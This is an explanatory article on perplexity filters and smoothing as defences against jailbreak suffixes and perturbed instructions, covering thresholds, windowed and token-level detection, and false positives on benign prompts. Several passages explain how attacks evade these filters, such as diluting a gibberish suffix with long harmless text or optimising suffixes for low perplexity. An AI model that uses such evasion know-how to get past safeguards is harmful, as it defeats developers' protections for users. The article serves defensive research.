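# Perplexity filtering and smoothing as defences against adversarial prompts, and their cost on clean inputs

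## Adversarial prompts, perplexity, and how a defence is scored

Perplexity filtering and smoothing defend large language models against adversarial prompts by working on the prompt and leaving the model unchanged. A perplexity filter flags a prompt when a language model assigns its wording too low a probability. Randomised smoothing runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and combines the results. Perplexity smoothing replaces words in the prompt with more probable ones.

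These defences rely on some attacks adding or altering text until the prompt no longer reads like ordinary writing. But many harmless prompts don't read like ordinary writing either, and a change that disrupts an attack can also disrupt a harmless question. Anyone considering such a defence needs to know how often it interferes with harmless prompts.

### Jailbreaks and perturbed instructions

An adversarial prompt is one written or altered to cause either of two rather different problems: the model does what its developer or user does not want, or it fails at its task.

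Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. People devised early jailbreaks themselves, usually by writing an elaborate scenario. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated this with a search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a string to the end of the unchanged forbidden request.

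The added string is called an adversarial suffix, and it is typically gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests defences against suffixes that are 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Without any defence, the attack worked 79% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 96% of the time on Guanaco-7B, the two small open models used in the search for suffixes. It also worked 70% of the time on Falcon-7B, which was not used in the search, but only 4% of the time on ChatGLM-6B.

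The other problem arises in harmless work. Suppose a company uses a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, combining the same instruction with each review. If that instruction contains typos or badly chosen synonyms, the model may misunderstand the task and make errors throughout the batch. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) includes an instruction to identify how a "given pair of sentences" relate that became one about a "made coupling of condemns", because the software replaced "sentences" with a synonym for its legal meaning. Single-character edits look milder, such as the change from "Determine" to "Qetermine" in *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

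In both studies, software searched for the most damaging edits, so the losses are closer to the worst case than to the effect of careless typing. Across the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, word swaps reduced performance by about a third on average, and character edits by about a fifth. Averaged over all types of edit, performance fell by 69% for Vicuna-13B but only 8% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had an easier test, though, because attacking it directly cost too much and the team instead reused prompts built against ChatGPT.

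Typos and spacing changes still reduce the accuracy of newer models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found a drop of several points, even for the largest models it tested, and found that commercial frontier models lose about as much as open ones.

The vocabulary in this literature is loose. Zhu and colleagues use "adversarial prompt" even for users' innocent mistakes, and admit that this stretches the term. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, and its categories fit the two problems fairly well. A jailbreak is "misuse enablement", in which the attacker gets round restrictions on what the system may produce. Making a system perform its intended task badly is an "integrity violation", though an instruction can be perturbed without an attacker.

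The two problems also call for different outcomes. A defence against jailbreaks succeeds if the attacker gets no forbidden answer, so a refusal is enough. A user who has mistyped an instruction wants the answer that the correct spelling would have produced, and blocking the prompt doesn't provide it.

### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a textbook example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A chatbot writes by drawing one token at a time from such distributions.

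The same machinery can score text that already exists. One runs the model along the text and notes, at each position, the probability it gave to the token that is really there. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of the whole text, but every extra token makes the product smaller, so a long text always looks less probable than its own opening. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging over the tokens. For a text of n tokens, where p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second given the first, and so on:

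perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, and their mean is about −1.04. The exponential of 1.04 gives a perplexity of about 2.83. This can be read as the model being, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token a probability of 1.

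Adding a fifth token with a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity to about 9.1, more than triple its previous value. In a prompt of 500 otherwise similar tokens, the same token would raise the perplexity by only about 1%, which is why some filters also score short stretches of a prompt separately.

A gibberish suffix is a run of unlikely tokens. Jain and colleagues note that perplexity rises as soon as a sequence is not fluent, contains grammar mistakes or does not follow from the preceding text. None of these properties depends on whether the prompt is malicious.

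Perplexity also depends on which model scores the text, because that model supplies the probabilities. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored every prompt with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model than the chatbots under attack. Jain and colleagues instead used "self-perplexity", where the protected model scores its own prompts. Jurafsky and Martin warn that scores from models with very different tokenizers are hard to compare, because perplexity is averaged over tokens and the models may split the same text into different tokens.

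Perplexity depends on how it is calculated, even for the same model and text. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* scores a standard set of Wikipedia text with a version of GPT-2 that can take in 1,024 tokens at a time. Cutting the text into separate blocks gives a perplexity of 19.44. Overlapping the blocks, so that the model has more context for most of its predictions, gives 16.44. A threshold of 1,000 therefore means little unless the reader knows which model produced the scores and how. Some papers set their thresholds on the logarithm of perplexity, which would be 1.04 in the four-token example. Taking the logarithm changes the numbers but not which prompts a filter can separate.

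### What the scores measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that obtain the response the attacker wanted. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) writes it as the average of a judge's scores, where each response scores 1 if it contains the forbidden content and 0 if it does not. The judge may be a search for a tell-tale opening phrase, another language model, a trained classifier or a person. These judges can disagree, so two papers that report the same ASR may not have measured the same thing.

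A defence is also scored on its false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags or refuses. Clean inputs are benign prompts that nobody has attacked or perturbed. Even a low false positive rate can be a problem, because attacks are rare in most settings. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, a filter that catches every attack and wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs will flag about 50 harmless prompts for each attack.

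Clean accuracy is how well the defended model does its task on clean inputs. Many papers call it nominal performance, and the word "accuracy" is sometimes used loosely. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), for example, measured it with one test of whether models follow specific requirements and another of whether their responses match human preferences.

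For perturbed instructions the usual measure is the Performance Drop Rate (PDR), which Zhu and colleagues introduced. It is the fraction of its clean accuracy that a model loses when the instruction is perturbed:

PDR = 1 − (accuracy with the perturbed instruction / accuracy with the clean instruction)

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, solved 90% of a sample of 100 school mathematics problems, and 70% once the prompts contained typos. The typos went into the test prompts generally, not just into a fixed instruction. The performance drop rate (PDR) is 1 − 0.70/0.90, or about 0.22. A negative PDR means the model did better with the perturbed wording, which occasionally happens.

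A defence's attack success rate (ASR) is meaningful only alongside its score on clean inputs, because it is easy to do perfectly on just one of the two. Robey and colleagues point out that a model which never outputs anything is safe from every jailbreak. Its ASR is zero, but its false positive rate is 100% and it is useless. They add that changing every character of a prompt would also stop any attack, since the model would receive only nonsense. An undefended model has no false positives and keeps its clean accuracy, but every attack still works.

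Zou and colleagues observe that computer vision has had defences against adversarial images for years, but almost nobody uses the best ones, partly because they make the systems noticeably worse on clean images.

Some authors measure missed attacks and false alarms with a single score. Alon and Kamfonas use the F2 score, which combines recall (the share of attacks that the detector catches) with precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks). They chose it because it gives recall more weight, which favours catching attacks over sparing harmless prompts. They also say that the right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so a developer whose users suffer more from refusals could reasonably rank the same detectors differently.

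PDR also needs to be reported alongside clean accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues compute a defended model's PDR with the defence active on both clean and perturbed instructions, so it may not reflect a loss of clean accuracy. Suppose a defence cut accuracy from 80% to 40% on clean instructions and from 60% to 30% on perturbed ones. The PDR would be 0.25 both with and without the defence. Agrawal and colleagues deal with this by reporting clean accuracy separately. Their undefended models averaged 80.1% on clean instructions, with a PDR of 0.174 under word swaps and 0.077 under character edits, which are losses of roughly 14 and 6 percentage points.

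One also cannot infer robustness from clean accuracy. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared 41 models at identifying what a user is asking for. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best clean accuracy on the main test but lost nearly nine times as much to typos as the closely related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *AgentPerturb* (2026) changed one element of each task in a set of longer tasks that models carry out as agents, and measured the effect with a relative measure like PDR. All ten frontier models performed worse, with average drops of 21.8% on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. Two of them had the same clean score of 64.0, but one lost almost three times as much as the other.

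### Three ways to harm a clean input

The most obvious harm is refusal, where a filter flags a harmless prompt and the user gets no answer. This is annoying, but the user can notice the refusal and reword the prompt. The false positive rate directly measures how often harmless prompts are flagged.

A defence that passes on only a rewritten version of the prompt, as paraphrasing and perplexity smoothing do, can also damage the wording before the model reads it. If the rewriting replaces an unusual drug name with a more common word, the model will answer a question about something else, perhaps fluently. Because no prompt is refused, the false positive rate stays at zero. The harm will show up only in a test of clean accuracy that includes the kind of wording the defence tends to spoil. Jain and colleagues found that paraphrased instructions work well in most settings but can make the model's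 answers worse.

The remaining harm is that the model answers a damaged copy of the prompt. The defence in *SmoothLLM* makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters a set percentage of the characters in each, and collects a response to every copy. It then takes a majority vote on whether the responses amount to a jailbreak and returns one that agrees with the majority. The model never answers the prompt as the user typed it, so even when the vote correctly finds a prompt harmless, the user receives a reply to a version with some characters scrambled. Unlike a rewriting defence, this one still has the original prompt after the vote, so it could avoid this harm by returning an answer to that prompt instead.

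## Perplexity thresholds on whole prompts and on windows

A perplexity filter runs before the chat model answers. It needs only a scoring model and a threshold T:

1. Compute the prompt's perplexity with the scoring model.
2. Compare the result with T.
3. If the perplexity is below T, pass the prompt to the chat model. Otherwise, block it.

A perplexity filter works without retraining the chat model, and scoring a prompt takes little computation. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for a library of chatbot safety checks, describes a filter that scores text with a large version of GPT-2. The filter takes about a tenth of a second on a GPU and about two seconds on a CPU when run as a separate service. If the protected model scores its own prompts, the filter may add no computation, because the model produces the necessary probabilities anyway.

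Instead of refusing a suspicious prompt, step 3 can pass it to another defence, such as paraphrasing, or use the flags to identify malicious users, as Jain and colleagues suggest. A false alarm then inconveniences the user less than a blocked prompt would.

The designer also decides which text to score. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested defences for Google's Gemini models against attackers who hide instructions in material the model retrieves, such as an email. Their filter scores only the retrieved email, since the attacker controls nothing else in the prompt, so odd wording in the user's own request can't trigger it. NVIDIA's filter scores the beginning and the end of an input separately, because GCG-style attacks add their strings there.

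### Choosing the threshold

Jain and colleagues set T to the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English. The filter therefore passes every one of these requests when it has no suffix. The chat model's own training is supposed to handle those requests, so the filter only has to detect the suffix that would defeat that training.

The weakness of this method is that T depends on a single extreme value from a narrow kind of text, because AdvBench requests are short and well formed. The procedure doesn't check how a page of code or a badly spelled question would score, and the filter flagged some benign instructions from another collection.

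Alon and Kamfonas used both attacks and ordinary prompts to set their threshold. They generated 1,407 prompts with GCG, added 79 jailbreaks written by people, and pooled these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven sources. Then they looked for the GPT-2 perplexity that gave the best F2 score. F2 belongs to a family of scores defined by

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

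where a larger β gives more weight to recall. With β = 2, a filter that catches every attack but is right in only half of its alarms scores 0.83. A filter that is always right but catches only half of the attacks scores 0.56.

The best threshold was 997, which Alon and Kamfonas rounded to 1,000. It gave an F2 score of 87.2% on their test data, compared with 83.3% for a threshold of 400. The lower threshold missed fewer attacks but flagged enough additional ordinary prompts to reduce the score, even though F2 weights missed attacks more heavily than false alarms.

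This optimum depends on the mix of prompts, since precision falls as attacks become rarer. Attacks made up less than 1% of the pooled data. A service with a smaller share of attacks would get a different F2 score from the same filter, and its best threshold would probably be higher.

A developer can avoid this dependence by first choosing a tolerable false positive rate and then using the threshold that produces it. Shi and colleagues did this with a set of benign emails. They tested the filter on attacks from beam search, an automated method that, like GCG, tends to produce gibberish. On Gemini 1.5 Flash the filter caught 75% of these attacks without flagging any benign email. On Gemini 1.5 Pro it caught 68% at a false positive rate of 1%.

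NVIDIA instead based its default threshold on attack prompts, setting it at 1,845.65, the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts made with GCG-style attacks. The filter catches 49 of the 50, with a false positive rate of 0.04% on NVIDIA's collection of harmless prompts. But NVIDIA set the threshold using the same 50 prompts, so this result is weak evidence that the filter would catch new attacks.

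A perplexity threshold that works on one body of text may work badly on another. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who plant text in product listings so that a language model will rank their products higher. Their defence includes a perplexity filter that scores short stretches of text with GPT-2, and they set its threshold at 20,000 using their own listings and web passages. On a different collection of product descriptions, a threshold of about 8,757 would have flagged 1% of the clean texts. At 20,000, the filter flagged only 0.23% of them, but it caught only 22% of the optimised attack strings.

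The two thresholds are not exactly comparable, because Yu and colleagues chose their threshold of 20,000 jointly with those of two other detectors, allowing 1% false positives for all three combined. Even so, they seem right to conclude that a perplexity threshold has to be calibrated on text from the setting where the filter will run.

### How a long prompt hides a suffix

Perplexity averages over tokens, so a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Measured in nats, the unit for the negative natural logarithm of a probability, a token with a probability of about 0.05 contributes 3 and one with a probability of about 0.00012 contributes 9.

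Suppose every ordinary token in a prompt contributes 3 nats and every token in a 20-token suffix contributes 9. Without the suffix, the prompt has a perplexity of about 20, whatever its length. With the suffix, the length of the ordinary part makes a large difference:

| Prompt | Average per token | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Perplexity of 10 tokens inside the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary tokens + 20 suffix tokens | 5.0 nats | about 148 | about 8,100 |
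| 400 ordinary tokens + 20 suffix tokens | 3.3 nats | about 27 | about 8,100 |

A threshold of 100 would stop the shorter prompt and pass the longer one, although the suffix is identical. A prompt with this suffix would fall below 100 once it contained 55 ordinary tokens. Lowering the threshold to 25 would catch the longer prompt too, but ordinary text scores 20 in this example, and real prompts vary by far more than the remaining 5 points.

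An attacker could exploit this by adding harmless sentences, if the suffix still works with the extra text around it. Dilution can also happen unintentionally, for instance when an application puts a user's message in the same prompt as a long document.

Windowed perplexity solves this problem by cutting the prompt into short stretches, computing the perplexity of each, and flagging the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. In the example, a 10-token window inside the suffix scores about 8,100 in both prompts. Yu and colleagues chose windows because a short adversarial string would barely change the perplexity of a long product description as a whole.

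The threshold has to be higher for windows than for whole prompts because ordinary text also contains improbable stretches, such as a web address or a list of foreign names. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes these just as it dilutes a suffix. Jain and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for their windowed filter, at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench.

A long harmless prompt is more likely than a short one to trigger a windowed filter because it contains more windows. If each window of clean text had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the filter would flag about 1% of clean prompts with 10 windows and about 10% of those with 100.

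Part of a long text may also go unscored. Yu and colleagues' filter scores only the first 1,024 tokens, and 457 of their 1,152 attack texts reached that limit. They recommend scoring long texts in overlapping segments.

### How long a window should be

When a suffix is shorter than the window, the ordinary tokens that share the window lower its perplexity. With the same numbers as before, a 10-token window containing five suffix tokens and five ordinary ones averages 6 nats per token, a perplexity of about 400 instead of 8,100. A 20-token window containing five suffix tokens would have a perplexity of only about 90.

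The position of the suffix matters too, because these filters usually cut the text into windows that don't overlap. With 10-token windows, a 10-token suffix may fall half into one window and half into the next, and each window would then score about 400. A 20-token suffix always fills at least one window.

Very short windows avoid dilution but make the filter sensitive to individual words. With a window of one token, a rare surname at 9 nats scores as high as the whole suffix. The best window length is a compromise that depends on the length of the attacker's string, which the defender doesn't know in advance.

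Published tests disagree on the best window length. Jain and colleagues tried several lengths on suffixes of 5, 10 and 20 tokens and found that a 10-token window worked best on average. Shi and colleagues got their best results with a 20-token window, which caught 81% of attacks with no false positives and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. A longer window would suit longer runs of gibberish, which may be why 20 tokens worked better on their emails.

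Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, compared windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens on six chat models. The best length was 1 token for two of the models, 10 for three and 15 for one. Windows of 20 tokens consistently did worse, which they attribute to averaging the suffix with the ordinary text around it. They made the test hard by taking most of the attacks from methods newer than GCG and using benign prompts with whole-prompt perplexities similar to those of attacks optimised for fluency. The best length differed between models even though they all faced the same kinds of attack, so a developer can't simply copy a window length from another filter.

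### What the filters caught in 2023

Both kinds of filter caught almost all prompts from the original GCG attack. Jain and colleagues tested them with five chat models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. The windowed filter caught every attack on all five models. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacks on ChatGLM-6B and none on the other four.

Alon and Kamfonas found that nearly 90% of their GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and that every relevant one was above 200. They had excluded the prompts that still carried GCG's starting suffix, a row of 20 exclamation marks separated by spaces, which had no harmful effect in their tests. Those prompts scored below 18. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and although a row of exclamation marks looks strange to a person, a language model can easily predict the next one after the first few.

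These attacks were not designed to evade a filter, so Jain and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, made with knowledge of the defence. They changed the GCG search to optimise suffixes for low perplexity as well as for causing a jailbreak, and varied the weight given to each goal.

The search rarely found suffixes that had low perplexity and still caused a jailbreak. When it put a lot of weight on low perplexity, the suffixes lost most of their ability to cause one. With less weight, they got past the whole-prompt filter, but the windowed filter still caught most of them. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 helped the attacker somewhat, because the shorter suffixes worked more often and were harder to detect.

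This surprised Jain and colleagues, because adaptive attacks had defeated all similar defences for image classifiers. They attribute the difference to text being harder to search. An attacker can adjust an image's pixels by tiny amounts in whatever direction helps, but a text attack has to replace whole tokens and run the model to see the effect of each replacement. Their attacks were limited to 513,000 model evaluations, and attacks of this kind require several orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images.

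They limited the finding to the search methods of the time and wrote that the weakness of those methods "may rapidly change in the future". Researchers have since built search methods that optimise for fluent suffixes from the start. The near-perfect detection rates of 2023 are best read as results about the original GCG.

### Labelling individual tokens

A windowed filter shows roughly where the suspicious text is, but its boundaries fall at fixed intervals. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead label every token as ordinary or adversarial. The paper appeared in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

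The method compares two explanations for each token. If the token is ordinary, its probability p₀ is the one a language model gives it in context. If it is adversarial, the method treats it as a random draw from all printable tokens, so its probability p₁ is one divided by the number of such tokens. This is a crude model of a GCG suffix, because GCG finds suffixes by search, but it is easy to compute.

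Choosing the likelier explanation for each token separately would flag every rare word. Hu and colleagues therefore add the assumption that adversarial tokens sit together. Let cᵢ be 1 if token i gets the label "adversarial" and 0 if it gets the label "ordinary". The method chooses the labels that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ −[(1 − cᵢ) log p₀,ᵢ + cᵢ log p₁,ᵢ] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ

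The first part measures how poorly the labels fit the tokens. The second adds a penalty of λ each time the label changes between neighbouring tokens, which discourages isolated labels. The third adds μ for every adversarial label, so a negative μ favours that label. By default, λ is 20 and μ is −1.

Suppose there are about 22,000 printable tokens, so that the penalty for a random draw is 10 nats. With μ at −1, the penalty for an adversarial label is 9 nats. If a token is improbable under the language model, with a penalty of 12 nats, the adversarial label reduces the penalty by 3 nats. A single such word in the middle of a sentence keeps its ordinary label, because marking it would reduce the penalty by 3 but add 40 for two label changes. A suffix at the end of the prompt needs only one change, which adds 20, so seven such tokens in a row are enough for the adversarial label to give the lower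 total penalty.

If λ is zero, neighbouring tokens have no influence, and this method amounts to a windowed filter with a window of one token. If λ is infinite, all tokens must have the same label, and the method becomes a threshold on the perplexity of the whole prompt. Values in between allow a suspicious stretch to have any length, so the user does not need to choose a window length but must still choose λ and μ.

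Hu and colleagues also had to correct for the first token of each prompt, which the method often flagged by mistake because a language model has no context for predicting it. They set the token's two probabilities equal, so that its label depends only on the next token.

A second version of the method uses the same quantities to compute probabilities instead of fixed labels. For one request to plan a theft from a charity, it gives a probability of 0.99997 that the prompt contains nothing adversarial. Adding a GCG suffix lowers that probability to about 10⁻²⁷. These extreme figures depend on the assumption about random tokens and shouldn't be taken as literal odds. Both versions need only one pass of a small language model, and the smallest GPT-2 runs on an ordinary processor.

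In the main test, Hu and colleagues used 107 prompts with GCG suffixes and 107 without. Both versions classified all 214 correctly. They were slightly less accurate on individual tokens. They correctly labelled about 98% of the adversarial tokens (recall), and about 89% of the tokens they labelled adversarial really were (precision). The F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, was about 0.94. Larger scoring models located the suffix boundaries more accurately.

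The perfect result comes from a small, narrow test. All the prompts without suffixes were plain requests taken from Zou and colleagues, and none contained the untidy text that real users send. Zero errors in 107 such prompts is also statistically compatible with a false positive rate of nearly 3%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on adversarial tokens being both improbable and adjacent, and that it may need revising if attacks change.

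Alshaalan and Rodrigues also combine evidence from neighbouring tokens, but they use a running total. At each position they measure the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. They subtract a typical value, taken from the developer's fixed instructions to the model, and divide by the usual spread. They add the result to this total, which cannot fall below zero. A single high-entropy position has little effect because the total soon drops again, but a sustained rise in entropy eventually takes the total over the threshold.

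This detector had a higher F1 score than the best windowed filter on all six models, though the gain ranged from almost nothing to 0.08. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running total of the log-probabilities used in perplexity scored still higher, with an F1 of 0.87 compared with 0.74 for the best window. The benefit therefore came mainly from keeping a running total, and switching to entropy lowered the score. Alshaalan and Rodrigues preferred entropy because the developer's instructions provide a natural baseline for it.

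The running total was also better at locating the suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which it raised the alarm only inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed filters. The other 20% were benign. Since the benchmark contained equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, this implies that the running total wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of the benign ones.

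## Why ordinary prompts get flagged

Perplexity filters rely on harmless text being predictable. Alon and Kamfonas found that complete sentences in standard English generally scored well below GCG attacks, but some of their ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and the high scores were most noticeable in words and phrases that contained code, mathematics, irregular symbols, spelling mistakes or other languages.

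### Short prompts and spelling mistakes

Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, which is unstable when there are very few of them. If the tokens of a four-token question average 8 nats, its perplexity is exp(8), or about 2,980, and a filter with a threshold of 1,000 flags it. If the same four tokens opened a 40-token prompt whose other tokens averaged 3 nats, the perplexity would be about 33.

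The first words of a prompt are also the hardest to predict, because the model has little or no context for them. They make up a large share of a short prompt.

Some prompts are too short to have a perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas list 33 of these from a collection of real conversations with GPT-4, including "Yes", "continue", "thanks" and "10". GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it, so in normal use it doesn't compute a probability for the first token, and a one-token prompt leaves nothing to average. The software then returns "not a number". Any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false, so whether the filter blocks the prompt depends on how the developer wrote the rule. A rule that blocks prompts scoring above 1,000 lets "Yes" through, but one that passes only prompts scoring below 1,000 blocks it.

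As Alon and Kamfonas point out, replies such as "Yes" make sense only as part of a conversation. A filter could score each new message with the earlier messages as context, which would help because "Yes" is easy to predict after a yes-or-no question.

Typing mistakes can have a large effect too. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the example "This film is good", which has a GPT-2 perplexity of 136.60. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,044.97, just past Alon and Kamfonas's threshold. Changing the word to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237.38. A tokenizer usually encodes a common word as a single token but splits a misspelled one into pieces that rarely follow each other in ordinary text.

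A 100-token prompt with one such mistake would easily pass the filter, but a prompt of any length with a mistake in every third word might not.

### Code, mathematics and random strings

Shi and colleagues warn that a single threshold and window length may not suit every topic, because code, URLs and mathematics can naturally have high perplexity. They expect this but give no false positive rate for such text.

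Some of this text would be unpredictable even for a perfect scoring model. URLs, licence keys and order numbers often contain randomly generated strings. If a string mixes capital letters, small letters and digits, each character has 62 possibilities and each pair has 62², or 3,844. If the tokenizer split the string into pairs, the string's perplexity would be about 3,844 even under the best possible model. In a long prompt, the rest of the text may lower the overall perplexity enough to pass a whole-prompt filter, but a 20-character key could fill a 10-token window by itself.

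Numbers in a mathematics problem cause a milder version of the same difficulty, because the model can't predict which digits follow "multiply 48,317 by". Code is more predictable in principle because its syntax repeats, so its score depends more on the scoring model's training data. GPT-2 was trained mainly on web pages. A model trained on more code would probably predict programs better, except for their arbitrary names and constants.

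Perplexity also varies widely among retrieved documents. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports a mean of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1 for clean passages from one question-answering collection. In the same paper, clean financial passages tended to score higher than the planted documents the filter was meant to catch.

### Languages the scoring model knows poorly

A language model is worse at predicting languages that were rare in its training text. Tokenization adds to the problem. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur most often in a text corpus. Common English words become single tokens, while words in a script that is rare in the corpus stay in fragments. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of 你好吗, a three-character Chinese greeting that GPT-2 splits into six tokens.

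Splitting text into more tokens can lower its perplexity. Suppose a word has a total loss of 9 nats under a model. As one token, the word has a perplexity of about 8,100. If the tokenizer splits it into three tokens that share the loss equally, the average is 3 nats per token and the perplexity is about 20. Two equally improbable words can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold. Developers can't tell from a language's script alone whether it will score too high, so they have to measure it.

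Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested how well a filter works when benign prompts have high perplexity. They took half of their benign prompts from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a collection of English instructions. They first chose benign prompts whose perplexities matched those of attacks optimised for fluency. They then repeated the test using benign prompts with two and three times those perplexities and the same 724 attacks.

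A filter with 15-token windows flagged 37% of the benign prompts in the first test, 49% in the second and 99% in the third. Alshaalan and Rodrigues reset the threshold for each test to get the best F1 score, so an outdated threshold doesn't explain the 99%. The perplexity scores of attacks and benign prompts overlapped so much that flagging nearly everything gave the best F1, which is around 0.65 when there are about as many attacks as benign prompts.

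These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the percentages are a better guide to what happens to a user whose normal prompts all score high than to average traffic. The test also excluded Swahili and Finnish because the tokenizer handled them so strangely, and users of such languages may have the most trouble with a filter. The detector that Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose, which keeps a running total of entropy, had lower false positive rates of 29%, 20% and 18%. They recommend checking false positives separately for each language and subject area.

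### How many benign prompts fail

Jain and colleagues ran their filters on AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions used to compare chat models. Each of five models scored the prompts itself. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each filter wrongly flagged.

| Model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.06% | 14.78% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.73% | 3.85% |
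| Guanaco | 5.71% | 16.15% |
| ChatGLM | 4.35% | 2.48% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.58% | 7.08% |
| Average | 6.29% | 8.87% |

On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of benign prompts and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues round these rates up to about one prompt in ten and conclude that blocking so many harmless requests would be "untenable".

The averages combine very different results for different models. The windowed filter flagged 16% of the prompts with Guanaco but only 2.5% with ChatGLM. It also flagged slightly fewer prompts than the whole-prompt filter with ChatGLM and MPT-Chat, so windows don't always cause more false alarms. Each filter had its own threshold, and the strictness of that threshold mattered as much as whether the filter used windows.

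The thresholds were all set using the short English requests in AdvBench, so they may not suit a spreadsheet formula or a question in Thai. AlpacaEval is more varied, but a filter on a service for programmers or multilingual customers could easily flag more than 6.3% of ordinary prompts.

A looser threshold and tidier prompts can give a much lower rate. Alon and Kamfonas used 174,923 ordinary prompts:

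- 116,862 came from Tapir, a collection for training models to follow instructions.
- 24,926 came from Platypus, which contains science and reasoning questions.
- 16,141 contained passages from three collections made for reading tasks.
- 10,000 were instructions about Python code.
- 6,994 were messages that people had typed to GPT-4.

Only the last group, 4% of the total, came from real conversations with a chatbot. Most of the others were complete instructions or contained long passages of edited prose, which a model can predict fairly well.

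One can estimate the number of false alarms from the F2 scores that Alon and Kamfonas report with and without human-written jailbreaks. If a perplexity threshold of 1,000 missed all of those jailbreaks, which have perplexity similar to ordinary text, it wrongly flagged between 20 and 90 of about 26,000 ordinary test prompts, or less than 0.4%. The same calculation gives about 1% for a threshold of 400. These rates are far below the 6.3% on AlpacaEval, so a developer can't assume that either study's false positive rate will hold elsewhere.

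### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches every attack. If the filter also flags 6.29% of harmless prompts, the average rate for Jain and colleagues' whole-prompt filter, it flags about 623 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 14% of the 723 flagged prompts are attacks.

In general, if a is the share of prompts that are attacks, r is the filter's recall and f is its false positive rate, then

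share of flags that are attacks = a × r / (a × r + (1 − a) × f)

The next table shows the result for a filter that catches every attack.

| Attacks per 10,000 prompts | Share of flags that are attacks, at a 6.29% false positive rate | Share of flags that are attacks, at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 9% |
| 100 | 14% | 50% |
| 500 | 46% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 92% |

Which row of the table applies depends on what counts as an attack. Alshaalan and Rodrigues cite logs from deployed systems in which 3% to 10% of inputs were toxic or unsafe. But most people who ask for something harmful probably use plain words, which don't have the high perplexity that triggers the filter. The share of prompts with a gibberish suffix is likely to be much smaller, so a typical service belongs nearer the top of the table.

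Shi and colleagues, writing about Google's models, consider even a 1% false positive rate high. At that rate, a service that handles a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

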